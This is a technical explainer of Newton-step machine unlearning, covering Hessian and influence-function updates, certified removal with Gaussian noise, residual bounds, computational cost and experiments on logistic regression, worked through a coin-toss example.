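# Newton-step unlearning: Hessian approximations, Gaussian noise and how accurate the shortcuts are

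## What a Newton step removes and why noise is added

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though certain examples had never been in its training data. Some of the demand comes from law, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Developers also find out after training that a dataset contained poisoned examples (planted to make the model misbehave), copyrighted text, or images that nobody should have collected. Deleting these records from the database doesn't change the model. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss function measuring error on the examples, and every example has slightly affected their values.

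Developers can remove the influence of a set of training examples, called the forget set, by training a new model from scratch on the remaining examples, called the retained data. This retrained model is the standard for every other method. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) calls a method exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as retrained models, and approximate otherwise. It gives time and money as reasons to use an approximate method, since a large network can take weeks to train and cost millions of dollars.

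One family of approximate unlearning methods is based on Newton's method for minimising functions. These methods start from the trained parameters, make a single correction using the slope and curvature of the loss on the retained data, and then add Gaussian noise. The correction removes nearly all of the deleted data's influence, and the noise hides what remains.

### Why closeness is not enough

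An unlearning method can land very near the retrained model and still fail to do its job. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The first input in a dataset is the vector (1, 0, 0, …) with target 1, the second is (0, 1, 0, …) with target 2, and so on, and a linear model with one weight per position is fitted to it. Only example 7 has a nonzero value in position 7, so no other example can move weight 7. If training starts from zero, or includes a penalty that pulls unused weights to zero, a model trained without example 7 has a weight 7 of exactly zero.

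Suppose someone deletes example 7 with an approximate method that shrinks weight 7 to 0.0001. The resulting model is within 0.0001 of the retrained one and makes practically the same predictions. But anyone who reads the weights can see that example 7 was in the training data, because a non-zero value for weight 7, however small, can only come from training on that example.

### Deriving the step

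A model with one parameter can illustrate the whole method. Suppose a coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses, and we fit the log-odds of heads, w = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of heads. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the tosses, 100·ln(1 + eʷ) − 60w, with no regularisation (penalty on large parameter values). Its gradient, 100p − 60, is zero at p = 0.6, so the trained parameter is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.4055. The second derivative of the loss, its curvature, is 100·p(1 − p), which equals 24 at that point.

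If one head is removed, the retained data are 59 heads and 40 tails, and retraining gives ln(59 / 40) = 0.38866. Retraining is easy for a coin. For a network, it means the full training run that unlearning is meant to avoid, so the question is how much of the retrained result can be computed from the trained model.

Let w be the trained parameters, g the gradient of the retained loss at w, and H the Hessian of the retained loss at w, the matrix of its second derivatives. Near w, a second-order expansion gives the retained loss after a small change s:

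L(w + s) ≈ L(w) + gᵀs + ½ sᵀH s

The right-hand side is a quadratic bowl in s. Its gradient is g + Hs, and setting that to zero gives s = −H⁻¹g. The Newton step is therefore

w_new = w − H⁻¹g

When w is at a minimum of the original training loss, the gradient g over the retained data can be computed from the deleted examples alone. The total gradient is zero there, and it is the sum of g and the forget set's gradient f, so g = −f. The step becomes w + H⁻¹f.

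In the coin example, the deleted head contributes a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the retained gradient is +0.4, which matches the direct calculation 99 × 0.6 − 59 = 0.4. The retained curvature is 99 × 0.24 = 23.76. The Newton step moves the parameter down by 0.4 / 23.76 = 0.01684, to 0.38863. Retraining gave 0.38866.

The step misses by a small amount only because the expansion treats the curvature as constant. The coin's curvature rises slightly as p moves from 0.6 towards 0.5, so the step goes a little too far. Least-squares regression has an exactly quadratic loss, so its curvature is constant and, as Guo and colleagues point out, the step reproduces retraining and needs no noise.

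The shortcut g = −f is valid only if training has reached the minimum. If the coin's training stops early, at w = 0.4000, the shortcut gives 0.3831, an error of 0.0055, which is about 200 times the earlier one. Recomputing the gradient on the retained tosses and stepping from there gives 0.38865, which is accurate. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) reports the same problem with a linear model that predicts depth from image features. The leftover training gradient added directly to the error of the Newton update. The update's guarantee was useless after 1,000 training iterations and became competitive only from about 5,000.

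The curvature also carries information that the trained parameter lacks. A fitted value of 0.4055 could come from 6 heads in 10 tosses, 60 in 100 or 600 in 1,000, and removing one head should change it to 0.2231, 0.3887 or 0.4038 respectively. A method that uses only the fitted value and the deleted head cannot determine which result is right. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use this kind of ambiguity to prove impossibility theorems in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, they prove that no method working from the trained model and forget set alone can offer a fixed finite guarantee on all datasets while staying useful. Newton methods avoid this limit because they also use the curvature, which distinguishes the three coins with values of 2.4, 24 and 240. A developer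 who stored the Hessian at training time can subtract the forget set's share of it and take the step without touching the retained data.

### The influence function

A cheaper update differs from the Newton step in one matrix. Instead of deleting the forget set outright, imagine turning its weight in the loss down from 1 to 1 − t and following the minimum as it moves. At t = 0 the minimum moves at the rate H₀⁻¹f, where H₀ is the Hessian of the full training set, forget set included. The influence function takes that initial rate and extrapolates it in a straight line to t = 1:

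w_new = w + H₀⁻¹f

For one head, the influence function gives 0.4055 − 0.4 / 24 = 0.38880. Its error is about five times that of the Newton step, though both are tiny. The gap widens when the forget set is large. Removing 30 heads leaves 30 heads and 40 tails, and retraining gives ln(30 / 40) = −0.288, so the model now assigns tails the higher probability. The Newton step gives −0.309. The influence function gives −0.095, which only slightly favors tails. It divides by the curvature of 100 tosses when only 70 remain, so its step is 70% as long as the Newton step.

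The same thing happens with real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups of related examples that made up 0.25% to 25% of the training set. Influence functions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 against actual retraining, but they generally underestimated how much a removal changed the model. The one-step Newton estimate tracked the actual changes much more closely. A good ranking is enough for finding which data mattered most, but unlearning also needs the size of the change, because the noise has to cover whatever the step leaves behind.

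The Newton step's advantage over the influence function depends on the number of parameters, d, and the number of deleted examples, k. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives error rates for logistic regression on normally distributed features, with n training examples and both k and d far below √n. For a randomly chosen forget set, the Newton error is of order kd / n², and the distance between the Newton and influence function estimates is of order (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5) / n². The ratio of that distance to the Newton error is √(k/d) + √(d/k), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 parameters and 10 deletions, this is a factor of about ten in favour of the Newton step.

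For the worst choice of forget set, the same paper finds that both errors grow with k² once k is large. The coin example roughly agrees, even though it falls outside the paper's assumptions. Deleting thirty heads instead of one multiplies k² by 900 and the Newton residual, the distance left between the updated parameter and the retrained one, by about 760. Because the coin example has only one parameter, it probably understates how much the Newton step helps in larger models.

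The influence function is still used because it takes less computation. One inverse of H₀ serves every deletion request, whereas the Newton step needs the Hessian of the remaining data, and so a new inverse for each request. Both ideas predate unlearning. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the Newton version to work by Pregibon in 1981 and the influence function to robust statistics in the 1970s, where statisticians wanted to know how much a single observation could change an estimate.

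### Certified removal and the Gaussian mechanism

The coin's Newton step landed 0.00003 from the retrained value, and without noise an outsider can still detect the deletion from that gap. Suppose the outsider knows the retained tosses, 59 heads and 40 tails, and reads the released parameter to six decimals. The value is 0.388658 if the model never saw another toss, 0.388630 if the Newton step removed a head, and 0.388602 if it removed a tail. So the outsider learns that a toss was deleted and whether it was a head or a tail. Guo and colleagues make the same point about larger models, where the gradient left on the retained data may be very small but its direction can still carry information about the deleted example.

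The standard they propose instead is certified removal, which compares probability distributions. Let U be the output of the unlearning procedure and R the output of retraining, both random. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

P(U ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ T) + δ  and  P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ T) + δ

When ε is near zero, the two distributions are almost the same. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes where the ratio falls outside its bounds. The definition adapts differential privacy, an older guarantee that the distribution of trained models barely depends on any single training example.

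Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain this guarantee in terms of an adversary who receives a model and has to decide whether it came from retraining or from unlearning. If ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and the adversary accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a retrained model for an unlearned one, the inequality limits the chance of recognizing an unlearned model to 1.65 × 5%, a little over 8%, compared with 5% for blind guessing.

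The coin's fit is deterministic, so retraining always returns the same number, and any deviation from it proves the model was not retrained. Randomness therefore has to be added. Guo and colleagues add it during training, as a random linear term in the loss. Others add it to the finished parameters and compare the noisy unlearned model with an equally noisy retrained one. The coin example uses the second method because it is simpler to follow.

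The standard tool is the Gaussian mechanism. If two procedures produce parameters at most Δ apart, and each adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, then the outputs are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable when

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

For two bell curves of width σ with centres Δ apart, the logarithm of the ratio of their heights at a random draw from one of them is normally distributed, with mean Δ² / 2σ² and standard deviation Δ / σ. Increasing σ brings this log ratio closer to zero, and the formula sets σ large enough that the log ratio exceeds ε with probability below δ.

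For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ = 9.69 Δ. The table shows σ for the coin, with Δ set to the actual distance to the retrained value in each case.

| Update | Residual, 1 head removed | Noise σ | Residual, 30 heads removed | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise only) | 0.0168 | 0.163 | 0.693 | 6.72 |
| Influence function | 0.00014 | 0.0014 | 0.193 | 1.87 |
| Newton step | 0.000028 | 0.00027 | 0.021 | 0.205 |

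When one head is deleted, the Newton step cuts the noise by a factor of about 600. Without the step, σ is 0.163, nearly as large as the standard error from having only 99 tosses (about 0.205), so the noise would erase much of what the model learned. When 30 heads are deleted, the noise without a step makes the model unusable, since a random shift of 6.7 in log-odds turns a fair coin into one that lands heads 99.9% or 0.1% of the time. The Newton step reduces the noise to about the size of the ordinary sampling error.

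Two refinements matter later. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that the formula above is wasteful and holds only for ε below 1. They replace it with an exact condition, valid for any ε:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A computer solves it for σ in no time. In the coin's setting it gives 7.03 Δ instead of 9.69 Δ, a saving of almost half the variance. The other refinement concerns size. The noise hits every coordinate, so in a model with d parameters its total length is about σ√d, and at 10 million parameters √d is already more than 3,000.

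Indistinguishability alone does not make a good unlearning method. Radić and colleagues note that a procedure which ignores its input and always returns the same random model satisfies the definition. The certificate is useful only if the noise is small enough to leave a working model, which is why the accuracy of the step matters.

### Bounding the residual in advance

The noise levels in the table are unrealistic because they are calculated from the realised residual. Computing that residual requires the retrained model, and anyone who had that model would release it instead.

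Even if the exact residual were known, fitting the noise to it would not work, because the noise level would then depend on the deleted example. With 59 heads and 40 tails retained, the residual is 0.000028 if the deleted toss was a head and 0.000056 if it was a tail. The noise would be twice as wide for a tail, so someone who learned the noise level would learn the toss. The guarantee also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one carrying the same noise. Retraining has no access to the forget set, so the noise level could not be calculated there.

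Benarroch and colleagues deliberately accept part of this drawback. They fit the noise to each deletion request, so the certificate covers only that request, and they account separately for what the noise level itself discloses. In their depth-prediction experiment, the median example needed about an eleventh of the noise required to cover every training example. But the guarantee is weaker than the usual one, which has to hold whichever examples someone asks to delete.

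For the usual guarantee, Δ has to be an upper bound on the residual over every possible request. If the bound must also hold for every dataset, no finite Δ works in the coin example. With 99 heads and one tail, deleting the tail sends the retrained log-odds to infinity, while the Newton step stops at 5.6. Regularisation prevents this because a penalty on large weights keeps the curvature above a fixed minimum. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, found that a less demanding bound is enough. Unlearning only compares models that share the same retained data, so the bound has to cover every possible forget set but can take the retained data as given.

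This is easy to do for the coin. With 59 heads and 40 tails retained, the one deleted toss was either heads or tails, and the larger residual of the two cases is 0.000056. The certified noise is therefore 0.00054. Without a Newton step, the larger shift is 0.0247, so the noise would have to be 0.24.

A real model cannot list its cases, so somebody has to prove a bound. Heinzler and colleagues give one for the Newton step on a convex loss:

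Δ ≤ m²L²M / (2n²λ³)

Here m is the number of deleted examples, n the number retained, L the largest gradient any single example can have, M the fastest rate at which the curvature can change, and λ the smallest curvature of the average loss over the retained examples. If the coin's parameter must stay between −1 and 1, then L = 1, M ≈ 0.096 and λ ≈ 0.197, and the bound is 0.00065. This is about twelve times the true worst case, so the noise grows by the same factor, to 0.0063, which is still nearly forty times less than the noise needed without a Newton step.

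Proved bounds are usually loose like this, mainly because of λ, the smallest curvature of the loss. The required noise scales as 1/λ³, so halving λ multiplies the noise by eight. Flat directions, where the curvature is close to zero, are common in models with many parameters. A deep network's loss is not convex, so its curvature can be negative in some directions, and then the bound does not apply.

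### What the exact step costs

The coin's Hessian was a single number, 23.76. For a model with d parameters, the Hessian is a d × d matrix. Storing it takes memory proportional to d², and inverting it with standard methods takes time proportional to d³.

A small logistic regression with 1,000 parameters has a Hessian with a million entries, which takes 4 megabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Inverting it takes on the order of a billion operations, a fraction of a second on a laptop.

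For a model with 10 million parameters, a small image classifier by current standards, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries and takes up 400 terabytes. Inverting it takes on the order of 10²¹ operations, or about twelve days on a machine that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second and could hold the matrix in memory. The Newton step uses the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, so each new deletion request requires repeating the computation.

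Filling in the matrix also takes order d²n operations for n examples, according to Guo and colleagues, who do it before any deletion request arrives. For a million examples, that means 10¹² operations for the small model and 10²⁰ for the large one. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that a standard Newton-step algorithm needs a total of at least order nd² + d^2.38 operations to process even one deletion. The exponent 2.38 assumes matrix algorithms that are fast in theory but hard to use in practice.

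The Newton step can be computed without writing out the Hessian. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) does this with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only multiplies the Hessian by vectors, and adds Gaussian noise before releasing the model. Each multiplication takes about as much work as computing a few gradients. But on a large dataset each one requires a pass over the retained data, and every request needs a fresh run. The method also requires positive curvature in every direction, which deep networks do not have.

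Most work on larger models replaces the Hessian with something that takes less computation. The replacement may be the Fisher information matrix or its empirical version, the curvature of a small block of chosen parameters, or a factored form that stores each layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices.

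## Exact Hessian on logistic regression: certified removal by Guo and colleagues

Logistic regression models are small enough that their Hessian can be computed exactly. For example, a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s in images of 28 × 28 pixels has only 784 weights. Guo and colleagues designed their removal method for models of this kind. The method takes a Newton step with the exact Hessian and relies on noise that the developer added to the training loss before any deletion request.

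### The update and its residual

The training loss is

L(w) = Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one example, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation). The penalty grows with n, so every example brings its own share of it, and deleting an example takes that share away too. For a deleted example xₙ the gradient to undo is therefore f = λw + ∇ℓ(wᵀxₙ, yₙ), and the update is w_new = w + H⁻¹f, as before.

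For logistic regression the retained Hessian is

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λ(n − 1)I

where pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for example i and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the coin's curvature, spread over many directions. The second keeps the curvature at λ(n − 1) or more in every direction, whatever the data look like. The coin with 99 heads and one tail had no such floor. H changes with the weights, because the probabilities do, so the developer has to form it again after each removal.

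Guo and colleagues track the gradient of the retained loss at the updated weights, rather than the distance from those weights to the retrained model. This gradient residual is zero only at the retrained model, and its norm divided by λ(n − 1) is an upper bound on the distance.

The residual comes entirely from changes in curvature. Before the step, the retained gradient is −f. If the curvature stayed at H along the whole step s = H⁻¹f, the gradient would change by Hs = f and end at zero. But the Hessian changes slightly along the step, and the residual is that change multiplied by the step. Suppose every input has length at most 1, and let γ be the fastest rate at which the curvature of one example's loss can change. The Hessian then changes by at most γ(n − 1)‖s‖, so the residual is at most γ(n − 1)‖s‖².

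A limit on the step finishes the argument. Let C be the largest gradient that ℓ can have on one example. At the minimum the penalty's pull, λn‖w‖, balances n gradients of length at most C, so λ‖w‖ ≤ C and f is no longer than 2C. The curvature is at least λ(n − 1), which makes the step no longer than 2C / (λ(n − 1)). Substituting gives the worst-case bound:

‖residual‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Dividing this by λ(n − 1) gives a parameter distance with λ³ in the denominator, as in the bound from Heinzler and colleagues.

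For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1 / (λ²(n − 1)). The training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has roughly 12,000 images of 3s and 8s. With n = 12,000 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 83. Leaving the model unchanged would give a better guarantee, because its retained gradient is −f, whose length is at most 2. For this n, the worst-case bound is below 2 only when λ is above about 0.0065.

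A second bound uses the actual step. Let X be the matrix of retained inputs, one per row. Only the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) change as the weights move, so the residual is Xᵀ times a diagonal matrix of those changes times Xs. No entry of the diagonal matrix exceeds γ‖s‖, which gives

‖residual‖ ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

where ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. Guo and colleagues call this the data-dependent bound. Every quantity in it is available once the developer has computed the step, and 1/λ² has gone. There is still some slack. The factor γ = 1/4 is generous, since the curvature p(1 − p) never changes faster than 0.096 per unit of log-odds, and averaging the drift over the step, where it starts from zero, would halve the result again.

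### A random term in the loss

To hide the residual, Guo and colleagues add a term bᵀw to the training loss, where b is a random vector drawn once. They take this technique, called loss perturbation, from earlier work on differentially private training.

In the coin example, adding a term bw changes the gradient to 100p − 60 + b, which moves the minimum to p = (60 − b) / 100. This is the fit the model would reach if b fewer heads had come up. When b is random, someone who sees the fitted parameter can no longer work out the exact number of heads.

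When b is near zero, deleting one head with a Newton step leaves the gradient of the retained loss, including the b term, at about −0.0007. The updated parameter therefore doesn't quite minimize that loss, but it is the exact minimum when b is replaced by b + 0.0007. Retraining on the remaining 59 heads and 40 tails with that draw would have produced the same parameter. An outsider who knows the 99 tosses can recover the sum b + 0.0007 from the parameter but can't separate its two terms. If b has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.0007 hardly changes how likely any value of the sum is.

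The general proof follows the same line. If the residual is never longer than ε′, unlearning and retraining differ by a shift of at most ε′ in the distribution of b, so this is the Gaussian mechanism applied to the gradient. Guo and colleagues draw each coordinate of b from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = cε′ / ε, which gives δ = 1.5 · exp(−c² / 2)

For δ = 0.0001, c is 4.39. At ε = 1, the exact condition of Balle and Wang would need only about 3.2, so the same noise could hide a residual over a third larger.

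Guo and colleagues also offer a distribution that gives δ = 0, with a density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖ / ε′). For d weights, the typical length of b is then dε′ / ε, compared with about 4.39·√d·ε′ / ε for the normal distribution. With 784 weights, that makes b more than six times as long.

The noise is added during training, rather than to the finished weights after the step, because retraining has to be random too. With loss perturbation, every model has its noise from the start, so a removal is a plain Newton step with no new noise. The step doesn't use the noise vector b, because the linear term containing b has no curvature and cancels between the full loss and the retained loss. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025), which applies the same update to the classifier layer of a deep network, confirms this algebraically.

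The term also shifts the weights by roughly −H⁻¹b. The weights barely move in directions that the data constrain tightly, and most of the shift is in directions that the data constrain weakly. Because the developer fixes σ before any deletion request arrives, the noise level can't reveal who made one.

The drawback is that everyone uses the noisier model from the first day, even if no one ever requests deletion. Benarroch and colleagues avoid this by training without noise and adding it only in the unlearning phase.

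The method is also weak against anyone who kept a copy of the old model. Both versions contain the same b, so the difference between them is exactly H⁻¹f, with no noise to hide it. An outsider who has both versions and the retained data can compute H, multiply the difference by it, and recover f. Subtracting λw from f leaves a multiple of the deleted input. Guo and colleagues certify each released model by itself, and their guarantee doesn't cover this comparison. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* defines a stricter certificate that applies to a whole sequence of unlearned models.

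The worst-case bound also needed a correction. In an erratum, Guo and colleagues credit Lu Yi with finding that the inequality λ‖w‖ ≤ C ignores the random term b. Including b raises the limit to C + ‖b‖ / n, and because b can be arbitrarily long, the bound holds only with high probability. The effect is small in practice. With σ = 10 and 784 weights, ‖b‖ is about 280, which adds roughly 0.02 to a limit of 2 when n is 12,000. The data-dependent bound needs no change because it uses the measured f.

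### The removal budget

For a model trained with noise σ, the noise rule lets the residual grow to σε / c before the certificate fails. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this limit is 2.28. Each removal adds its data-dependent bound to a running total. If a removal would push the total past 2.28, the developer retrains on the remaining data with a fresh b and resets the total to zero.

If the running total used the worst-case bound, the budget would be nearly useless at moderate regularisation. With 12,000 images and λ = 0.1, each removal would add 0.0083 to the total, and the budget would last for about 270 removals. At λ = 0.01 it would last for two. At λ = 0.001 the first removal would add 83, which exceeds the budget, so the developer would retrain every time.

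When deletions come one at a time, the bound on the total residual grows linearly. After the first removal, the weights exactly minimize a loss whose random term is b − u₁, where u₁ is the first residual. The next Newton step therefore also starts from an exact minimum, and it leaves a residual u₂. The sum u₁ + u₂ has norm at most 2ε′, and after T removals the bound is Tε′.

Deleting m examples in one step can use more of the budget than deleting them one at a time. The forget gradient, and therefore the step, can be up to m times as long, and the residual depends on the square of the step. The worst-case bound becomes 4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m)). Removing ten images together can use 100 units of budget, compared with 10 for ten separate removals, although the batch needs only one matrix inversion instead of ten. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the Hessian, which a batch removal computes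 once and separate removals recompute each time. In the coin example, one Newton step for thirty heads missed the retrained value by 0.021, whereas thirty single steps, each with recomputed curvature, miss it by less than 0.001.

Large batches are common when the unwanted information is spread out. A leaked home address may appear in thousands of posts, and deleting them all would use a lot of the budget and discard harmless text. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023) correct the examples instead of deleting them. Their update uses the difference between the gradients of the old and corrected versions, so each post contributes only as much as the correction changes its gradient. They add the same random linear term to the loss and prove a certificate for strongly convex losses, such as regularised logistic regression. For deep networks they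 report experiments but no proof.

### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four classification tasks, all with δ = 0.0001. The Newton update changes only a linear classifier in each task, but the classifier's input differs between tasks.

| Task | Input to the linear classifier | Time per removal | Time to train again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | Raw pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
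| LSUN, ten kinds of scene | Features from a public image network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST, film reviews | Features from a public language model | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN, house numbers | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

Guo and colleagues varied λ and σ on MNIST. Raising either allowed more removals before retraining and lowered test accuracy. A larger λ shrinks the residual, but at very high values the penalty dominates the loss and the classifier stops fitting the digits.

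Guo and colleagues took a million images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. An existing image network, pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, converted each photograph into features, and they trained ten linear classifiers on those features, one per kind of scene. At ε = 1, a version that could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the ordinary classifiers.

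Guo and colleagues call this drop in accuracy small, but the error rate rises from 11.4% to 16.7%, an increase of nearly half. Handling 10,000 requests one by one takes about 80 minutes of computing with the Newton update and two weeks with retraining. But a developer who can collect the requests and retrain every night needs only two minutes of computing a night, keeps the 88.6% accuracy, and has an exact guarantee. For a linear model on stored features, the certified update is therefore worth the lost accuracy mainly when each deletion has to take effect at once.

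On SST, where the classifier decides whether a film review is positive, the ordinary model reached 89.0% accuracy. Guo and colleagues again found that a small loss of accuracy allowed a large number of removals, each about 870 times faster than retraining.

### Loose bounds and unusual examples

The bound on the gradient residual determines how quickly removals use up the budget. On MNIST, Guo and colleagues plotted the worst-case bound, the data-dependent bound and the true gradient residual as removals accumulated. The data-dependent bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, so it allows several orders of magnitude more removals. It was still far above the true residual.

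Some of that gap arises because the data-dependent bound assumes that each retained example's curvature responds to the full length of the step, when it responds only to the part of the step along that example's input. The bound also assumes that the changes in curvature reinforce each other, but some examples gain curvature while others lose it, so the changes partly cancel.

A developer who has stored b could compute the residual itself with one pass over the retained data. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* describes a similar procedure, which measures the retained gradient after every Newton step and continues optimising if that gradient is too large. The pass takes longer as the dataset grows, but after some matrix work in advance, a developer can compute the data-dependent bound in time that doesn't depend on the number of examples.

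The same accounting applies to graph models. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) compares the same three quantities on Cora, a network of papers that cite each other. Its method retrains when the accumulated data-dependent bound exceeds the budget. The method uses approximate features, which add an error term to the bound. That term depends only on the current approximation, so it doesn't accumulate across removals.

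Some training points are also much harder to remove than others. Guo and colleagues ranked the MNIST training images by the length of the update needed to remove them. Oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the longest updates, and typical images the shortest. Both parts of H⁻¹f contribute. The classifier is unsure of a strange digit, so that digit's gradient is large. If few other images have ink in the same places, the curvature in that direction is low, and the inverse Hessian magnifies the gradient. The coin example shows a mild version of this effect, since tails were the rarer outcome and removing one left twice the residual that removing a head did.

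Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove a bound that explains the pattern. With an L2 penalty, the distance between the trained and the retrained model is at most the deleted share of the data, times the size of the retrained model's gradient on the deleted examples, divided by the strength of the penalty. If the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well, the two models are close. It predicts an unusual example poorly, so deleting that example uses up more of the budget and brings the next retraining closer.

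### Only the last layer

Three of the four experiments train a linear classifier on top of a fixed neural network. With the features fixed, the loss is convex in the classifier's weights and has a single minimum, and the Hessian is small enough to compute exactly, as the method requires. The image network in the LSUN experiment produces about 2,000 features per picture, so each classifier's Hessian has about four million entries. The network itself has at least tens of millions of weights, so its Hessian would be far larger.

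The certificate then covers the classifier's weights and takes the features as given. It extends to the whole model only if the features contain no trace of the deleted example. Guo and colleagues justify this by assuming that the network learned from public data, which nobody will ask to remove. Yet their opening example of data that people might want removed is Flickr users' photographs in the training sets of vision models. People in the billion Instagram pictures that shaped the features could make the same request. Updating the last layer would not help them, because their pictures influenced the features and may never have been among the classifier's training examples.

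When the features come from private data, Guo and colleagues train the network that produces them with differential privacy. A differentially private model needs no removal step, since its distribution barely depends on any one example. Certified removal is a weaker requirement. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the closest one, is not differentially private, but deleting a record from it removes that record perfectly. The last layer can therefore use less noise than the network below it. The two guarantees add, so combining an (ε₁, δ₁)-private network with an (ε₂, δ₂)-certified last layer gives (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal.

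Guo and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with a small convolutional network and a requirement to support ten removals. At ε of about 0.1, a network trained privately from end to end classified 22.7% of the digits correctly. A linear layer that supports removal, trained on private features, reached 71.2% because it could partly correct for the noise in the features.

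Removing an example took 0.27 seconds, compared with an hour and a half for retraining, the largest saving in the four experiments. Nearly all of the saving comes from leaving the network unchanged, which is legitimate only because the network is differentially private. That guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of examples deleted, so a network with ε = 0.01 for one deletion has ε = 0.1 for ten and 1 for a hundred. The developer may therefore have to retrain the network long before the linear layer reaches its own limit.

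Many developers fine-tune all the layers of a pretrained network on their own data. Neither justification applies in that case, because the features depend on examples that people may later withdraw and the training was not private. The loss over all the weights is also no longer convex. A Newton step on the last layer would still remove an example's influence on the classifier, but not its influence on the layers below.

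## Noise after the step: how much is needed and how many steps

Guo and colleagues add noise to the training loss. A developer can instead train without noise and add it to the parameters after the Newton step, before release. For a small model trained on plenty of data, one step and a little Gaussian noise are enough. For a model with about as many parameters as training examples, the number of steps depends on which kind of noise the certificate allows.

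### One step, then Gaussian noise

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, analysed this procedure for convex losses. The developer trains to the minimum, stores the parameters and the Hessian, and can then delete the training data. Anyone who wants a record deleted sends it in again with the request. The algorithm subtracts the record's contribution from the stored Hessian, takes the Newton step using the record's gradient, and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. The running time doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

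The certificate compares this output with a retrained model with the same noise added, so σ cannot depend on the number of records in a request. The developer has to fix a maximum number of deletions, m, and set σ for that number.

The proof uses the same constants as the earlier bound for convex losses: the largest gradient L, the fastest change in curvature M and the smallest curvature λ. But here all three limits must hold for the loss on every single example. Deleting m examples then moves the minimum by at most mL / (λn), and the Newton step misses the new minimum by up to M / (2λ) times the square of that distance. Sekhari and colleagues allow for twice the distance, which gives the bound

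Δ ≤ 2ML²m² / (λ³n²)

This is four times looser than the bound Heinzler and colleagues later proved, but it has the same scaling. The minimum moves in proportion to m/n, and the Newton step leaves an error proportional to m²/n².

Suppose L, M and λ all equal 1, and a developer deletes 100 of 100,000 examples. By this accounting the minimum can move by 0.002, and the residual after the step is at most 0.000002. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian mechanism needs σ = 0.02 without the step and 0.00002 with it.

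### Deletion capacity and where the dimension enters

The residual bound doesn't contain the number of parameters, d. The dimension enters with the noise. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, and a loss whose gradient never exceeds L can rise by at most Lσ√d over that distance. Leaving out logarithms and the constants L, M and λ, Sekhari and colleagues bound the excess test loss, compared with the best possible parameters, by

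√d · m² / (εn²) + m / n

The deletion capacity is the largest number of deleted examples, m, for which the expected excess risk stays within 0.01, even if an adversary chooses which ones to delete. Holding the noise term fixed and solving for m gives a capacity proportional to n / d^(1/4).

A natural alternative is to train the model with differential privacy, which needs no update after a deletion. Without a Newton step to shrink the shift of order m/n, the noise has to cover all of it. The noise term is then √d · m / (εn), and the capacity is proportional to n / √d. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, differential privacy allows 10,000 deletions and the Newton step allows 100,000. Sekhari and colleagues also show that methods that ignore the forget set cannot avoid the factor √d. For some losses, such a method cannot delete even one example unless n exceeds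 about √d / ε.

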